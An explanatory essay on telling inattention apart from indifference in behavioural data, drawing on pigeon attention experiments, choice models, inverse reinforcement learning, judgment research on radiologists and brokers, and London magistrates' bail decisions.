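# Inferring Which Considerations People Attend To from Their Behaviour Alone

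## What choices can and cannot show about what a person considered

Researchers in psychology, economics and machine learning often try to infer what matters to people from what they do. This is difficult when a choice does not respond to some factor, because the person may not care about the factor or may never have considered it. In a classic experiment on this problem, the psychologist George Reynolds trained two pigeons in 1961 to peck a lit key for food. *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes the procedure in detail. For three minutes at a time, the key showed a white triangle on a red background, and pecking produced food at irregular intervals. In other three-minute periods, it showed a white circle on green, and pecking produced nothing. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the food and showed each shape alone on black and each colour with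 no shape. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle, and the other pecked mostly at the red.

The training sessions could not have revealed this difference, since the triangle and the red always appeared together and a bird using either one would peck at the right times. Both elements also predicted food equally well, and both birds were working for the same food, so what they wanted can hardly explain the difference. The pigeons are an easy case because Reynolds had arranged what was worth pecking for and therefore knew what it was, whereas no one sets what a person wants from a flat or a job.

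Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of a stimulus, and by "attend" he meant only that the aspect controlled the bird's responses. Later experimenters doubted that a weak response to an element meant it had no control. In *Attention in the Pigeon*, Kendall and Mills (1979) trained birds to peck at a form on a coloured background, then showed the form by itself on a dark key. The birds pecked at the form less than at the colour alone. But in a follow-up test they pecked at it more than at a form they had never seen, so it had gained some control.

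Even pigeons with the same training and the same success can differ a good deal in how they spread their attention. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, taught six pigeons to sort pictures of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always indicated the correct category, and each of the others did so three times out of four. All six birds reached 90% correct. The researchers then tested them on pictures with circles missing and fitted a model that scored how evenly each bird spread its attention, from 0 (everything on one circle) to 1 (an even spread). The scores ranged from 0 to 0.87. The two fastest learners, which both needed five days, scored 0.22 and 0.70.

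### Attention and value

A *consideration* is any factor that could bear on a choice, such as the rent of a flat or the noise outside it. Psychologists call it a cue, choice researchers an attribute, and machine-learning researchers a feature. *Attention* is how strongly a consideration enters the process that produces a given choice, from not at all (0) to fully (1). Attention need not be conscious. A driver who slows down for a cyclist but cannot recall it afterwards was attending to the cyclist in this sense. The *value weight* of a consideration is how much it matters to the person at full attention. It is negative for things the person dislikes. The *effective weight* is attention multiplied by value weight, and in the simplest model this is what choices reveal. An effective weight near zero can come from *inattention*, where the consideration did not enter the choice, or from *indifference*,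 where it does not matter to the person.

Behaviour alone includes choices, actions and their timing, but excludes what people report, where they look and what their brains are doing. This boundary is a bit arbitrary. Castro and colleagues also recorded where on each picture their pigeons pecked. Pecks are actions, but the researchers used them much as others use eye-tracking in people. Such indirect measures of attention can mislead. One pigeon aimed only 23% of its pecks at the reliable circle the day before its first test, but then got every trial right when only that circle was shown.

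### Why the product does not split

The usual model of choice treats people as tending towards better options without always picking the best one:

> P(option) is proportional to exp(a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂ + …)

Here x₁ is how much of the first consideration the option has, a₁ is the person's attention to that consideration and w₁ is its value weight. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The probability of choosing an option is its result divided by the total for all the options. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a model of this form for people showing a robot how to do a task.

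With two options, A and B, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A is the sum, over all considerations, of aᵢwᵢ times the difference between A and B on consideration i. Someone who observes enough choices between enough different pairs can estimate those odds as precisely as they like and calculate each product aᵢwᵢ from them. But halving the attention aᵢ and doubling the value weight wᵢ leaves every choice probability unchanged. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would pin it down to one value, under stated assumptions. In this model, the effective weight aᵢwᵢ is identifiable, but its two factors are not.

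Suppose Ines and Tom are each choosing between two flats that are alike except that one is one unit noisier. Ines hates noise but barely notices it when she views a flat, while Tom notices all of it but minds it only a little.

| | Attention | Value weight | Effective weight | Picks the noisier flat | Picks it once someone points out the noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 0.2 | −5 | −1 | 27% | 0.7% |
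| Tom | 1 | −1 | −1 | 27% | 27% |

The noisier flat gets exp(−1), or 0.37, and the quieter one gets exp(0), or 1. So Ines and Tom each pick the noisier flat 0.37/1.37, or 27%, of the time. Pointing out the noise raises Ines's attention to 1, so her figure for the noisier flat falls to exp(−5), or 0.007, while Tom's stays at 0.37.

More data of the first kind would not help. A thousand choices would give each person's rate to within about three percentage points, and a million to within a tenth of a point, but the two rates would still agree. The remark about the noise separates Ines from Tom. It works as an *attention shifter*, something that changes whether people notice a consideration without changing the options or how much the consideration matters to them. The assumption that it changes only what people notice can fail, because a warning about the street might also persuade Tom that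 noise is worse than he had thought.

The mistake also distorts estimates of how much people would pay. Suppose Tom and Ines both attend fully to rent, and each €100 of monthly rent has a value weight of −1. Judging by their choices, each would pay €100 a month to avoid one unit of noise. That is right for Tom, but Ines would pay €500 if she noticed the reduction in noise.

An observer can still learn something about the value weight from choices. If attention cannot exceed 1, then whenever the effective weight is not zero, the value weight has the same sign and is at least as large in magnitude. Ines's choices therefore rule out a value weight of −0.5 but are consistent with −1 or anything lower. If her effective weight were exactly zero, her choices would be consistent with any value weight, and she might even like noise.

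Older versions of the model use a single number for how reliably a person follows their own values, and multiply all the weights by it. A tired or hurried person then seems to care less about everything, but the ratios between the weights stay the same, and so does the estimate of how much the person would pay for quiet. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own number. This is more realistic, since people can neglect one feature while being careful about another, but the ratios may then no longer reflect the person's values.

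All of this depends on what partial attention is. In the model, noise enters each of Ines's choices at a fifth of its full strength. If she instead missed the noise completely four times out of five and felt all of it the fifth time, she would pick the noisier flat about 40% of the time, because she would be equally likely to pick either flat whenever she missed the noise. Making the flat louder would not lower that rate unless it also made her notice more often, whereas Tom's rate would fall below 1% at five units. Under this theory, an observer could therefore tell Ines and Tom apart from their choices alone. But the observer would have to know that the theory is true, because the same 40% floor would appear if Ines always heard the noise and only minded it on some days.

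Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, treat attention as on or off. They prove that choices determine it uniquely, given data on what people choose when the options come with only one attribute at a time. Their model also assumes that every attribute ranks the options strictly, with no ties, which rules out indifference as a rival explanation by assumption.

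### Four causes of a near-zero estimate

Suppose a researcher fits the model to someone's choices between flats and gets a weight close to zero for noise. The person may be indifferent to noise. In that case their value weight is near zero, and drawing their attention to noise will not change their choices.

Alternatively, the person may not have been attending to the feature. Merker and colleagues point out that when attention to a feature is near zero, the observed behaviour is equally likely under any value weight. Slight attention makes the weight only a little easier to infer. If Ines's attention were 0.02 instead of 0.2, her effective weight would be −0.1 and she would pick the noisier flat 47.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin toss would take around 1,500 choices, and those choices still would not distinguish her from someone who attends fully and has a value weight of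 −0.1.

A third cause is that noise may never have varied in the data. If every flat on the list is equally loud, the noise term multiplies every option's figure by the same amount and cancels when each figure is divided by the total. The chapter *Static Discrete Choice Models* gives the general rule that adding a constant to every option's score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The choices then provide no estimate of the weight. But many fitting methods pull a weight towards zero when the data do not support any particular value, and the result can be mistaken for a finding that the person ignored noise. The same problem occurs when people teach robots. If an obstacle always sits at the far edge of the table, the teacher never has to steer around it.

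Lack of variation can also produce real inattention. The pigeons in *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969) learned to peck only at one combination of a light and a sound. The experimenter then held one of the two constant at its rewarded value and went on varying the other. In later tests the constant one had lost much of its control over the pecking. Someone who has only ever lived on loud streets may likewise have stopped listening, and an observer who finally sees that person choose between a loud flat and a quiet one could take the habit for a preference. (That is a guess about people from an experiment on birds.)

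Finally, noise may have varied, but always in step with something else. Anyone watching Reynolds's birds in training had the same problem, because the triangle and the red always appeared together. If each extra unit of noise comes with one unit of closeness to a tram stop, an observer can infer only the sum of the two effective weights from the choices. A sum of −1 could be −1 for noise and 0 for the tram, or −3 and +2. If the weights cancel, a person with strong feelings about both will seem indifferent to both. The remedy is to find quiet flats near the tram, or in Reynolds's case to show the triangle without the red.

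When two considerations coincide, minor details can determine which one a person uses. Vila and Monroy ran a version of Reynolds's experiment in which four students had to find a hidden escape point in a drawing of a collapsing Mayan temple. A coloured glyph and the right angle of a triangle both marked the spot. When each was tested separately, the glyph had more control than the angle over where all four students searched. In a second experiment, with glyphs of a different colour, the angle had more control.

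Better data can fix both faults. An observer who sees noise vary independently of the tram can estimate its effective weight properly. If the estimate is still close to zero, the observer must still decide whether the person didn't care about noise or didn't consider it.

### Machines that learn from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* teaches a machine what people want by letting it watch them. A *reward* is a numerical score for outcomes that an agent is modelled as trying to maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse problem, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour roughly maximises. The evidence is usually a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of actions by a person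 doing the task.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where people find it hard to specify exactly how to trade speed against other aims. It treated the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features, and the learner had to recover the task from the expert's example. The equation for the flats carries over almost unchanged, but each option is now a whole path through the task, and each x is the total of a feature along that path. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable.

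Skalse and Abate show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that many rewards can fit the same behaviour, even when the person being observed attends to everything. Amin and Singh give an extreme case in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where a reward that gives every action the same score fits any behaviour because it makes all behaviour optimal.

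Inattention makes things worse because the standard method doesn't account for it. Inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes that the demonstrator has an accurate and complete picture of the task, as Banerjee and colleagues note in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). The method therefore infers that whatever the demonstrator overlooks matters little or not at all to them, and the machine then acts on the inferred reward in situations the person never faced. A program that learned Ines's tastes from her past choices and then rented flats on her behalf would put her on a louder street for any saving above €100 a month, although she would want at least €500.

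## Radiologists judging ulcers: reading weights from ratings

Psychologists estimated effective weights long before inverse reinforcement learning existed, usually from ratings instead of choices. In *policy capturing*, a researcher describes a series of cases using the same set of cues, asks someone to rate each case, and fits a regression that predicts the ratings as a weighted sum of the cues. The fitted weights are estimates of effective weights, so a weight near zero is as ambiguous here as it was for the flats.

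In 1968, Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer used a related method to study how radiologists judge from signs on X-rays whether a stomach ulcer is malignant. Their 1971 paper, *Analyzing use of diagnostic signs*, demonstrates the technique with nine radiologists and seven signs.

For a radiologist, the value weight of a sign, such as an ulcer's ragged edge, is how strongly they would take it to indicate cancer if they attended to it fully. This differs from the way Ines cares about noise. A radiologist is indifferent to a sign if they believe it is not evidence for or against cancer.

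### Single signs and combinations

The researchers used analysis of variance to split the variation in each doctor's ratings into parts. One part is due to each sign alone, measured by how much the average rating shifts when the sign is present, across all the combinations of the other signs. Another part is due to combinations, where the effect of one sign depends on whether another is present. Experts generally say they judge by combinations. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports that the radiologists did so in many instances, but that combinations had only a slight influence overall. The sum of the signs' separate effects predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

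Slovic then tried the method on two stockbrokers. Broker A chose eleven factors he would want to know about a company, such as its dividend yield and the trend in its earnings. Each factor could take two values, which makes 2,048 possible companies. Slovic used a balanced selection of 128, and both brokers rated every one from 1 (strongly advise against buying) to 9 (strongly advise buying). Single factors accounted for about 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and combinations of factors for 7%. The figures for Broker B were 80% and 5%. Slovic describes the radiologists' percentages as comparable.

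These shares make combinations look less important than they are. Suppose a radiologist gives a rating of 1 when an ulcer has both a ragged edge and a thickened border, and 0 otherwise, and sees all four combinations equally often. Neither sign affects the rating without the other. But the average rating is 0.5 when the edge is ragged and 0 when it is smooth, and the same goes for the border. The analysis therefore attributes a third of the variance to each sign alone and only a third to the combination.

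Slovic recognised the difficulty and tried other measures. When he added up the sizes of the effects instead of their variances, which depend on the squares of the sizes, combinations made up 27% of the total for Broker A and 19% for Broker B. He also considered counting all the variance from any factor involved in a statistically significant combination, which raised the figures to 36% and 85%. So Broker B's reliance on combinations is 5%, 19% or 85%, depending on the definition.

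A person can also attend closely to a cue that has no average effect on their judgments. Broker A treated rising sales volume as a good sign when the stock's price was rising and as a bad one when the price was falling. If the two effects were equally large, they would cancel, and a regression on single factors would give volume a weight of zero. This adds a fifth possible cause of a near-zero estimate to the four in the case of the flats. A researcher can rule it out only by also testing combinations of factors.

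The method was better at explaining why experts disagree. In the 1971 paper, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer could trace disagreements between radiologists to differences in how they used the signs. The two brokers' ratings correlated at only 0.32, even though Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach. Broker A relied more on charts of price and volume, and Broker B on traditional measures such as earnings. But two experts' effective weights could differ because they notice different things or because they hold different beliefs.

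Broker A's results show how hard that is to settle. He had picked the eleven factors himself and had a detailed reason for each, yet only six had a significant effect of their own. Slovic suggests that it was perhaps too hard to use all eleven at once, which would be inattention. That is plausible, but it leans on what the broker said about his reasons, and his ratings alone would fit equally well with his thinking some of the factors unimportant. (Whether people can report their own weights accurately is a separate matter, which comes up later with people choosing homes and films.)

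### The lens model

Judgements about ulcers, unlike choices between flats, have a right answer. The psychologist Egon Brunswik built a framework for such judgements, the *lens model*, which *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains. A person cannot directly observe whether an ulcer is malignant or whether it will rain tomorrow, and has to infer it from cues. The cues stand between the person and the world like a lens. Each cue is related to the truth on one side and to the person's judgement on the other.

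Kenneth Hammond brought the model into the study of clinical judgement in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, and the median correlation was 0.47.

To see where a figure like that comes from, a researcher fits two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the person's judgements. Each then consists of a predicted part and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so the correlation between judgement and truth is the sum of two terms, one from the predicted parts and one from the remainders:

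> r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

This is the *lens model equation*. In the working paper *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected its components for 259 tasks from 78 earlier works, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements.

| Term | What it measures | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r_a (achievement) | Correlation between the judgements and the truth | 0.55 |
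| G (matching) | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | 0.81 |
| R_e (predictability) | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.79 |
| R_s (consistency) | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements | 0.80 |
| C | Correlation between the two remainders | 0.05 |

Putting the means into the equation gives 0.53 instead of 0.55, because averaging products is not the same as multiplying averages. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and also finds fairly high achievement on average.

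The equation separates causes of poor forecasts that look alike from outside. The weather may be hard to predict from the available cues (low R_e), or the forecaster may weight the cues wrongly (low G) or apply their own weights erratically (low R_s). Regressions fitted to people's own judgements apply the same weights every time, and Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that replacing people with them would raise the average correlation with the truth from 0.55 to 0.64.

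C is the term in the equation that comes closest to detecting a consideration the researcher left out. If a doctor notices an informative cue that was not recorded, both the diagnosis and the truth will vary with it, and the remainders will be correlated. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of 0.13 in tasks where people had to work out the cues for themselves, against 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. They infer that people in the first kind of task were using information missing from the models. But C can also rise when people correctly use the recorded cues in a non-linear way, so a high C does not prove that a cue is missing or identify which one.

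Knowing how well each sign predicts cancer does not separate inattention from indifference either. In the 1971 paper, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer compared each radiologist's use of the signs with statistical evidence on how well they predict cancer. A doctor who gives almost no weight to a predictive sign is making a mistake, but may have overlooked the sign or may wrongly believe that it is uninformative. The doctor would need a reminder in the first case and teaching in the second.

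### Good prediction with the wrong cues

A model can predict someone's judgements very well without containing the cues they used. Hoffman warned of this eight years before the ulcer study, arguing in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. His example is a judge whose ratings equal X + Y. The square root of X² + Y² + 2XY gives the same ratings whenever X + Y is not negative, so the ratings could not show which calculation the judge performed. The term "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemical formula describes each correctly but misses the difference in their crystal structure.

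Hoffman's two formulas use the same cues, but formulas with different cues can predict almost equally well, which is a more serious problem for anyone studying attention. Suppose a radiologist judges ulcers only by how ragged their edges are, and raggedness has a correlation of 0.9 with size. Because the radiologist is not perfectly consistent, the ratings have a correlation of 0.80 with raggedness. A formula that gives equal weight to raggedness and size would still have a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, even though the radiologist never used size.

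Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan made this point more generally in 1974. They showed that linear models with crude weights, such as equal ones, often predict nearly as well as models with carefully fitted weights, as long as each weight has the right sign. A model's success at predicting someone's judgments is therefore weak evidence that its weights reflect what the person attended to. Simple rules that look at one cue at a time may also predict as well as a weighted sum.

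The G in the lens model equation has the same weakness. If raggedness and size predicted cancer equally well, the doctor who ignored size would still have a G of 0.97. A high G therefore does not mean that a person attends to every cue that matters.

One of Hoffman's own cases shows how little we can learn about the way someone makes a judgment from how well a model predicts it. A psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores described an elaborate procedure in which some scores counted only in pairs and middling ones hardly mattered. A model built from his description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, and a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. His procedure may have been simpler than he thought, or it may have been complicated but closely approximated by a weighted sum.

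### When cues go together

With enough data, a regression can separate the effect of raggedness from that of size, since some ragged ulcers are small, but it needs more cases when the two cues are correlated. If their correlation is r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the cues were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so a researcher who would have needed 100 cases needs about 530 for the same precision.

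Most of the uncertainty is about how the weight is split between the two cues. At the same correlation, the estimate of the difference between the two weights has ten times the variance it would have if the cues were independent, while the estimate of their sum has about half the variance. The researcher therefore soon learns that the doctor uses at least one of raggedness and size, but takes far longer to learn whether it is one, the other or both.

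More data can fix this shortage, because the weights are identifiable unless one cue is an exact function of the others, as it was for the pigeons that always saw the triangle on red.

Regression can also give weight to a cue the judge never saw, if the judge responds to information that wasn't recorded. Hoffman imagined ratings that correlate 0.4 with one cue and zero with another, while the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The regression weights are 0.8 and −0.566, and he pointed out that the second would be the same even if the judge had never seen that cue. This cannot happen if the judge simply uses the first cue and makes random errors, because the ratings would then correlate 0.28 with the second cue, and its weight would be zero. The judge must also be responding to something else that cancels this correlation.

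Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each weight by the cue's correlation with the ratings and rescale the results to add up to 1. The first cue then gets 1 and the second gets 0. But a judge who used the second cue to correct the first could produce the same three correlations, and would wrongly appear to have ignored the second cue.

When there are many possible cues and a person probably uses only a few, researchers often use *sparse regression*. The most common form, the *lasso*, penalizes the total size of the weights, which makes many of them exactly zero. It is natural to read the remaining cues as the ones the person used.

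The lasso can pick the wrong signs however many cases it has. Suppose a doctor gives equal positive weight to two independent signs and ignores a third, which has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. One unit of weight on the third sign can substitute for 0.6 units on each of the others. This removes 1.2 units of penalty and adds only 1, so the lasso puts some weight on the sign the doctor ignored.

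The general test is to predict the unused cue from the used ones by regression and add up the coefficients, reversing the sign of any whose cue has a negative weight. The lasso can reliably leave out the unused cue only if the total lies between −1 and 1. Peng Zhao and Bin Yu named this requirement the *irrepresentable condition* in 2006. In the example the total is 1.2, so the condition fails. If the doctor had taken the second sign as evidence against cancer, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso would choose the right cues.

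Given enough cases, ordinary regression would find the right answer in both versions, because the third sign's weight is identifiable and equals zero. The lasso's error therefore comes from its penalty. A researcher can't check the condition for a real doctor without already knowing which signs the doctor uses, which is what the lasso was supposed to find out.

### Invented cases or real ones

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by inventing the cases. If every sign appears equally often with and without every other, the signs are uncorrelated, each weight is as precise as the number of cases allows, and the lasso can't select one sign in place of another that is correlated with it. Hoffman also wanted to control exactly what information the judge received because otherwise, he argued, nobody could tell what an interview or a stray impression had contributed to the judgment.

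Brunswik, by contrast, argued for *representative design*, in which the cases in a study resemble those the person meets in ordinary life, with the natural correlations left in. Kaufmann and colleagues complain that many studies cite Brunswik without using representative design. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory studies used uncorrelated cues, and none of the field studies did.

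The choice can affect what people attend to, as well as how precisely a researcher measures it. A doctor whose patients' ragged ulcers are nearly always large has little reason to check both signs. If shown invented ulcers that are ragged and tiny, the same doctor might start checking size, or might carry on as before and look careless. Karelaia and Hogarth found one large gap that may be related. In tasks with highly correlated cues, mean achievement was 0.61 in field studies and 0.36 in laboratory studies, although one of the two groups had only seven tasks.

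Describing a case in words or numbers changes attention too. A radiologist in a clinic has to find the ragged edge in the film before it can influence the diagnosis, but in a policy-capturing study the experimenter has already listed it. The list acts as an attention shifter, like the remark that made Ines notice the noise. If a doctor gives a listed sign no weight, that is better evidence of indifference than the same result from real films. But it is little evidence of whether the doctor would have spotted the sign unaided.

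## London magistrates deciding bail: two models of the same decisions

In a weighted-sum model, people add up all the cues, but someone with a long list of cases might check two or three and ignore the rest. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami compared these two accounts of London magistrates' bail decisions, first in her doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001), and then in a 2003 article, *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*.

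When a court in England or Wales adjourns a criminal case, a bench of magistrates, usually two or three, decides what happens to the defendant in the meantime. The bench can grant unconditional bail, attach conditions such as living at a particular address, or order custody. For four months from November 1997, Dhami and an assistant watched 342 of these decisions, 159 in outer London (Court A) and 183 in inner London (Court B). They recorded 25 cues, including the seriousness of the charge, the defendant's ties to the community, what the prosecution asked for, and what the police and any previous bench had decided. They also had access to the magistrates' written information, which observers in the public gallery don't see.

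### Franklin's rule and the matching heuristic

Both of Dhami's main models predict only whether a decision is punitive, meaning conditions or custody, or is unconditional bail.

*Franklin's rule* uses every cue. The researcher codes each cue as 0 or 1, works out how often benches were punitive at each value, and uses the higher rate as the cue's weight. For a new case, the researcher multiplies each code by its weight and adds up the results. The model predicts a punitive decision if this total is at least the average total in the cases used to build the model.

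The *matching heuristic* uses only a few cues. For each cue, the researcher finds the critical value, the one that occurs in more of the punitive decisions, and then ranks the cues by how often cases with that value ended punitively. In the model, a bench checks up to *k* cues in that order. It makes a punitive decision as soon as a cue has its critical value, and grants unconditional bail if none of the *k* cues does. The researcher tries every possible *k* and keeps the one that fits best.

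Here are two invented defendants, with invented weights and only six cues. A 1 counts against the defendant and is also the critical value.

| Cue | Weight | Reed | Shaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecution asks for conditions or custody | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Previous bench imposed conditions or custody | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Police imposed conditions or custody | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Serious charge | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
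| Strong evidence | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor bail record | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Franklin's rule, threshold 1.7** | | 0.9, so unconditional bail | 1.8, so punitive |
| **Matching heuristic, *k* = 3** | | punitive | unconditional bail |

The heuristic is closely related to *take-the-best*, a rule for choosing between two options. Someone asked which of two German cities is larger might first check whether they have heard of only one of them and, if so, pick that one. Otherwise they go through the remaining cues, best first, until one favours a city, and pick that city. In both rules, once a cue has settled the choice, later cues cannot change it, however many point the other way.

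### What the London benches seemed to follow

Dhami set aside 60 cases from each court, built the models on the rest, and tested how well the models predicted the 60 decisions. She did this ten times with different random splits. In Court A, the matching heuristic predicted an average of 91.8% of the held-out decisions correctly, against 86.3% for Franklin's rule (the thesis gives 80.4%). In Court B, the figures were 85.4% and 73.4%. The best *k* averaged about three in both courts.

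The results varied a good deal around these averages. According to the thesis, the heuristic gave the best predictions in seven of the ten tests on held-out cases. In Court B, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across the splits, compared with 5 for Franklin's rule.

The highest-ranked cues were mostly other people's decisions. In Court A's model, the bench checked whether the prosecution had asked for conditions or custody, then whether the previous bench had imposed either, then whether the police had. The first yes led to a punitive decision. The thesis's example for Court B starts with a previous conviction for a similar offence, followed by the decisions of the police and the previous bench. On this account, the benches ignored most of what the law told them to consider, such as community ties.

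The 2003 article reports that the cues the benches followed were not significantly correlated with the nature or seriousness of the offence. This makes it unlikely that the benches judged by seriousness alone and only appeared to follow the prosecution because prosecutors asked for custody in serious cases. The thesis does list some weak correlations, such as 0.16 between the prosecution's request and the seriousness of the charge in Court A. But 25 cues make 300 pairs, and about 15 of those would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

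Prosecutors and magistrates could still have been responding separately to something else, such as the defendant's record. Information on previous convictions was unavailable in 136 of Court B's 183 cases.

### Giving both models the same chances

Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer objected that the comparison was unfair because the heuristic had an extra free parameter. Dhami could choose the *k* that fitted best, while Franklin's rule had to use every cue. Their criticism began with an earlier experiment by Dhami and Peter Ayton that used the same procedure on invented cases. In *Bailing and jailing the unknown way* (2002), Bröder applied the procedure to simulated data and found that the conclusions drawn from it were invalid.

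Testing on held-out cases partly answers this objection, since a parameter that only fits quirks of the cases used for fitting won't help predict the held-out ones. But if most of the 25 cues are irrelevant, a model that can drop them has an advantage over one that can't, whether or not benches weigh the remaining cues.

Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, repeated the comparison but gave both models the same freedom. They coded 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town, both of whom declined to discuss how they reached their decisions. The researchers combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one score and split it at the median, so guessing would be right half the time.

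Leiser and Schatzberg let the number of cues vary in the weighing model too. They also changed how the heuristic's critical values are picked. Suppose 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women receive severe punishments. Dhami's method makes "male" the critical value because more men than women were punished severely. Leiser and Schatzberg found that using the rate of severe punishment worked better. In this example, that makes "female" the critical value, because the rate is 90% for women and 75% for men.

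With these changes, both kinds of model were around 60% accurate, and the weighing model's slight lead was not statistically significant. The best version of the heuristic used 1.7 cues on average, whereas the weighing model used at least six. When the researchers kept Dhami's way of choosing critical values but improved the weights in the weighing model, the weighing model did significantly better, so neither comparison reproduced the heuristic's advantage.

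A fit of 60% is poor, though, and two models can easily fit equally well when both miss much of what a judge is doing. Looking at cues one at a time missed some effects of their combinations. Judge A gave severe punishments to 89% of Arab defendants who failed to appear in court, but to only 45 to 49% of Arab defendants who appeared and of Jewish defendants, whether or not they appeared. Judge B showed no such pattern.

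Some weighted sums also make exactly the same decisions as the matching heuristic, so no adjustment to the contest can rule out weighing in general. Under the heuristic, a decision is punitive if *any* of the first *k* cues has its critical value. A weighted sum gives the same result if each of those cues has a weight of 1, every other cue has a weight of 0, and the threshold is 1. (A weighted sum can also reproduce take-the-best. With three yes-or-no cues, weights of 4, 2 and 1 always produce the same choice, because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it.) The only reason Franklin's rule could not reproduce the heuristic's decisions in Dhami's study is that a formula fixed its weights and threshold. Her results therefore count against that particular way of weighing cues, but leave open whether benches weigh cues at all.

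The two models produce identical decisions, so the decisions alone can't distinguish inattention from indifference. In the heuristic, the bench never considers community ties, while in the other model it may consider them fully and give them a value weight of zero.

Timing might show whether a bench stops at the first bad sign, since stopping there should make punitive decisions faster. In both London courts, punitive decisions took longer, and Dhami suggests that magistrates may have kept looking for more cues to justify them. I would not put much weight on either reading, but the timings don't support early stopping.

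The observers timed each hearing from when the case was called, so the times include the lawyers' arguments. A contested case would therefore take longer however the bench decided it.

### How much a cue could matter

When several models predict about equally well, a researcher can ask what they all have in common. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed a way to do this. They first measure how much a single model relies on a cue:

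> model reliance = error with the cue scrambled ÷ ordinary error

Scrambling means giving each case the cue's value from another case picked at random. A reliance of 1 means the model's error does not change, and 2 means it doubles. The researcher then collects every model of a chosen type whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's. The lowest and highest reliance among these models are the bounds, which Fisher and colleagues call *model class reliance*.

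Suppose a court makes a punitive decision in 50 of 100 cases. The prosecution asks for a punitive decision in half the cases, and the police had earlier made one in half. The prosecution and police agree in 90 cases, and the court follows them in 84 of those. In the other ten, the court sides with the prosecution six times and the police four times, in the same proportions whether the prosecution or the police was punitive.

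A rule that copies the prosecution makes 6 + 4 = 10 errors, and one that copies the police makes 6 + 6 = 12. If the margin is two errors in 100, both qualify. Two other rules also qualify, with 11 errors each. One is punitive when either the prosecution or the police were punitive, and the other is punitive only when both were.

| Rule | Errors | Errors with the prosecution's request scrambled | Reliance on the prosecution |
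| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the prosecution | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Punitive if either was | 11 | 31 | 2.8 |
| Punitive if both were | 11 | 31 | 2.8 |
| Copy the police | 12 | 12 | 1 |

No other rule based on these two cues makes 12 errors or fewer, so reliance on the prosecution ranges from 1 to 5. The bench may depend on the prosecution heavily or not at all. But scrambling both cues together raises the errors to 50 under all four rules, so reliance on the pair is between 4.2 and 5. If one of these rules is close to how the bench decides, its decisions depend heavily on at least one of the two cues.

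Correlated cues widen bounds like these for the same reason they make regression weights uncertain. In Court A, the prosecution's request and the police decision correlated at 0.68 in the 58 cases where both were known. Fisher and colleagues also offer a version that scrambles a cue only among cases that match on the other cues, which measures what that cue adds beyond the others. In the example, this cuts the upper bound from 5 to about 2.

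They applied the main method to COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants in the United States on how likely they are to reoffend. They could not inspect the system, so they studied models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and unrecorded stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models that predicted well depends on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. Conclusions about magistrates would need the same kind of assumption, which could fail if the magistrates noticed something that the observers did not record.

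### Cases that would separate the models

Only the ten cases where the police and prosecution disagree can distinguish copying one from copying the other. Suppose the court then hears 100 more such cases, half where only the prosecution is punitive and half where only the police are, and sides with the prosecution in 90% of each half. Copying the police would be wrong in 90 cases, and each of the two combined rules would be wrong in 50. Only copying the prosecution would stay within the margin, and both bounds would be 5.

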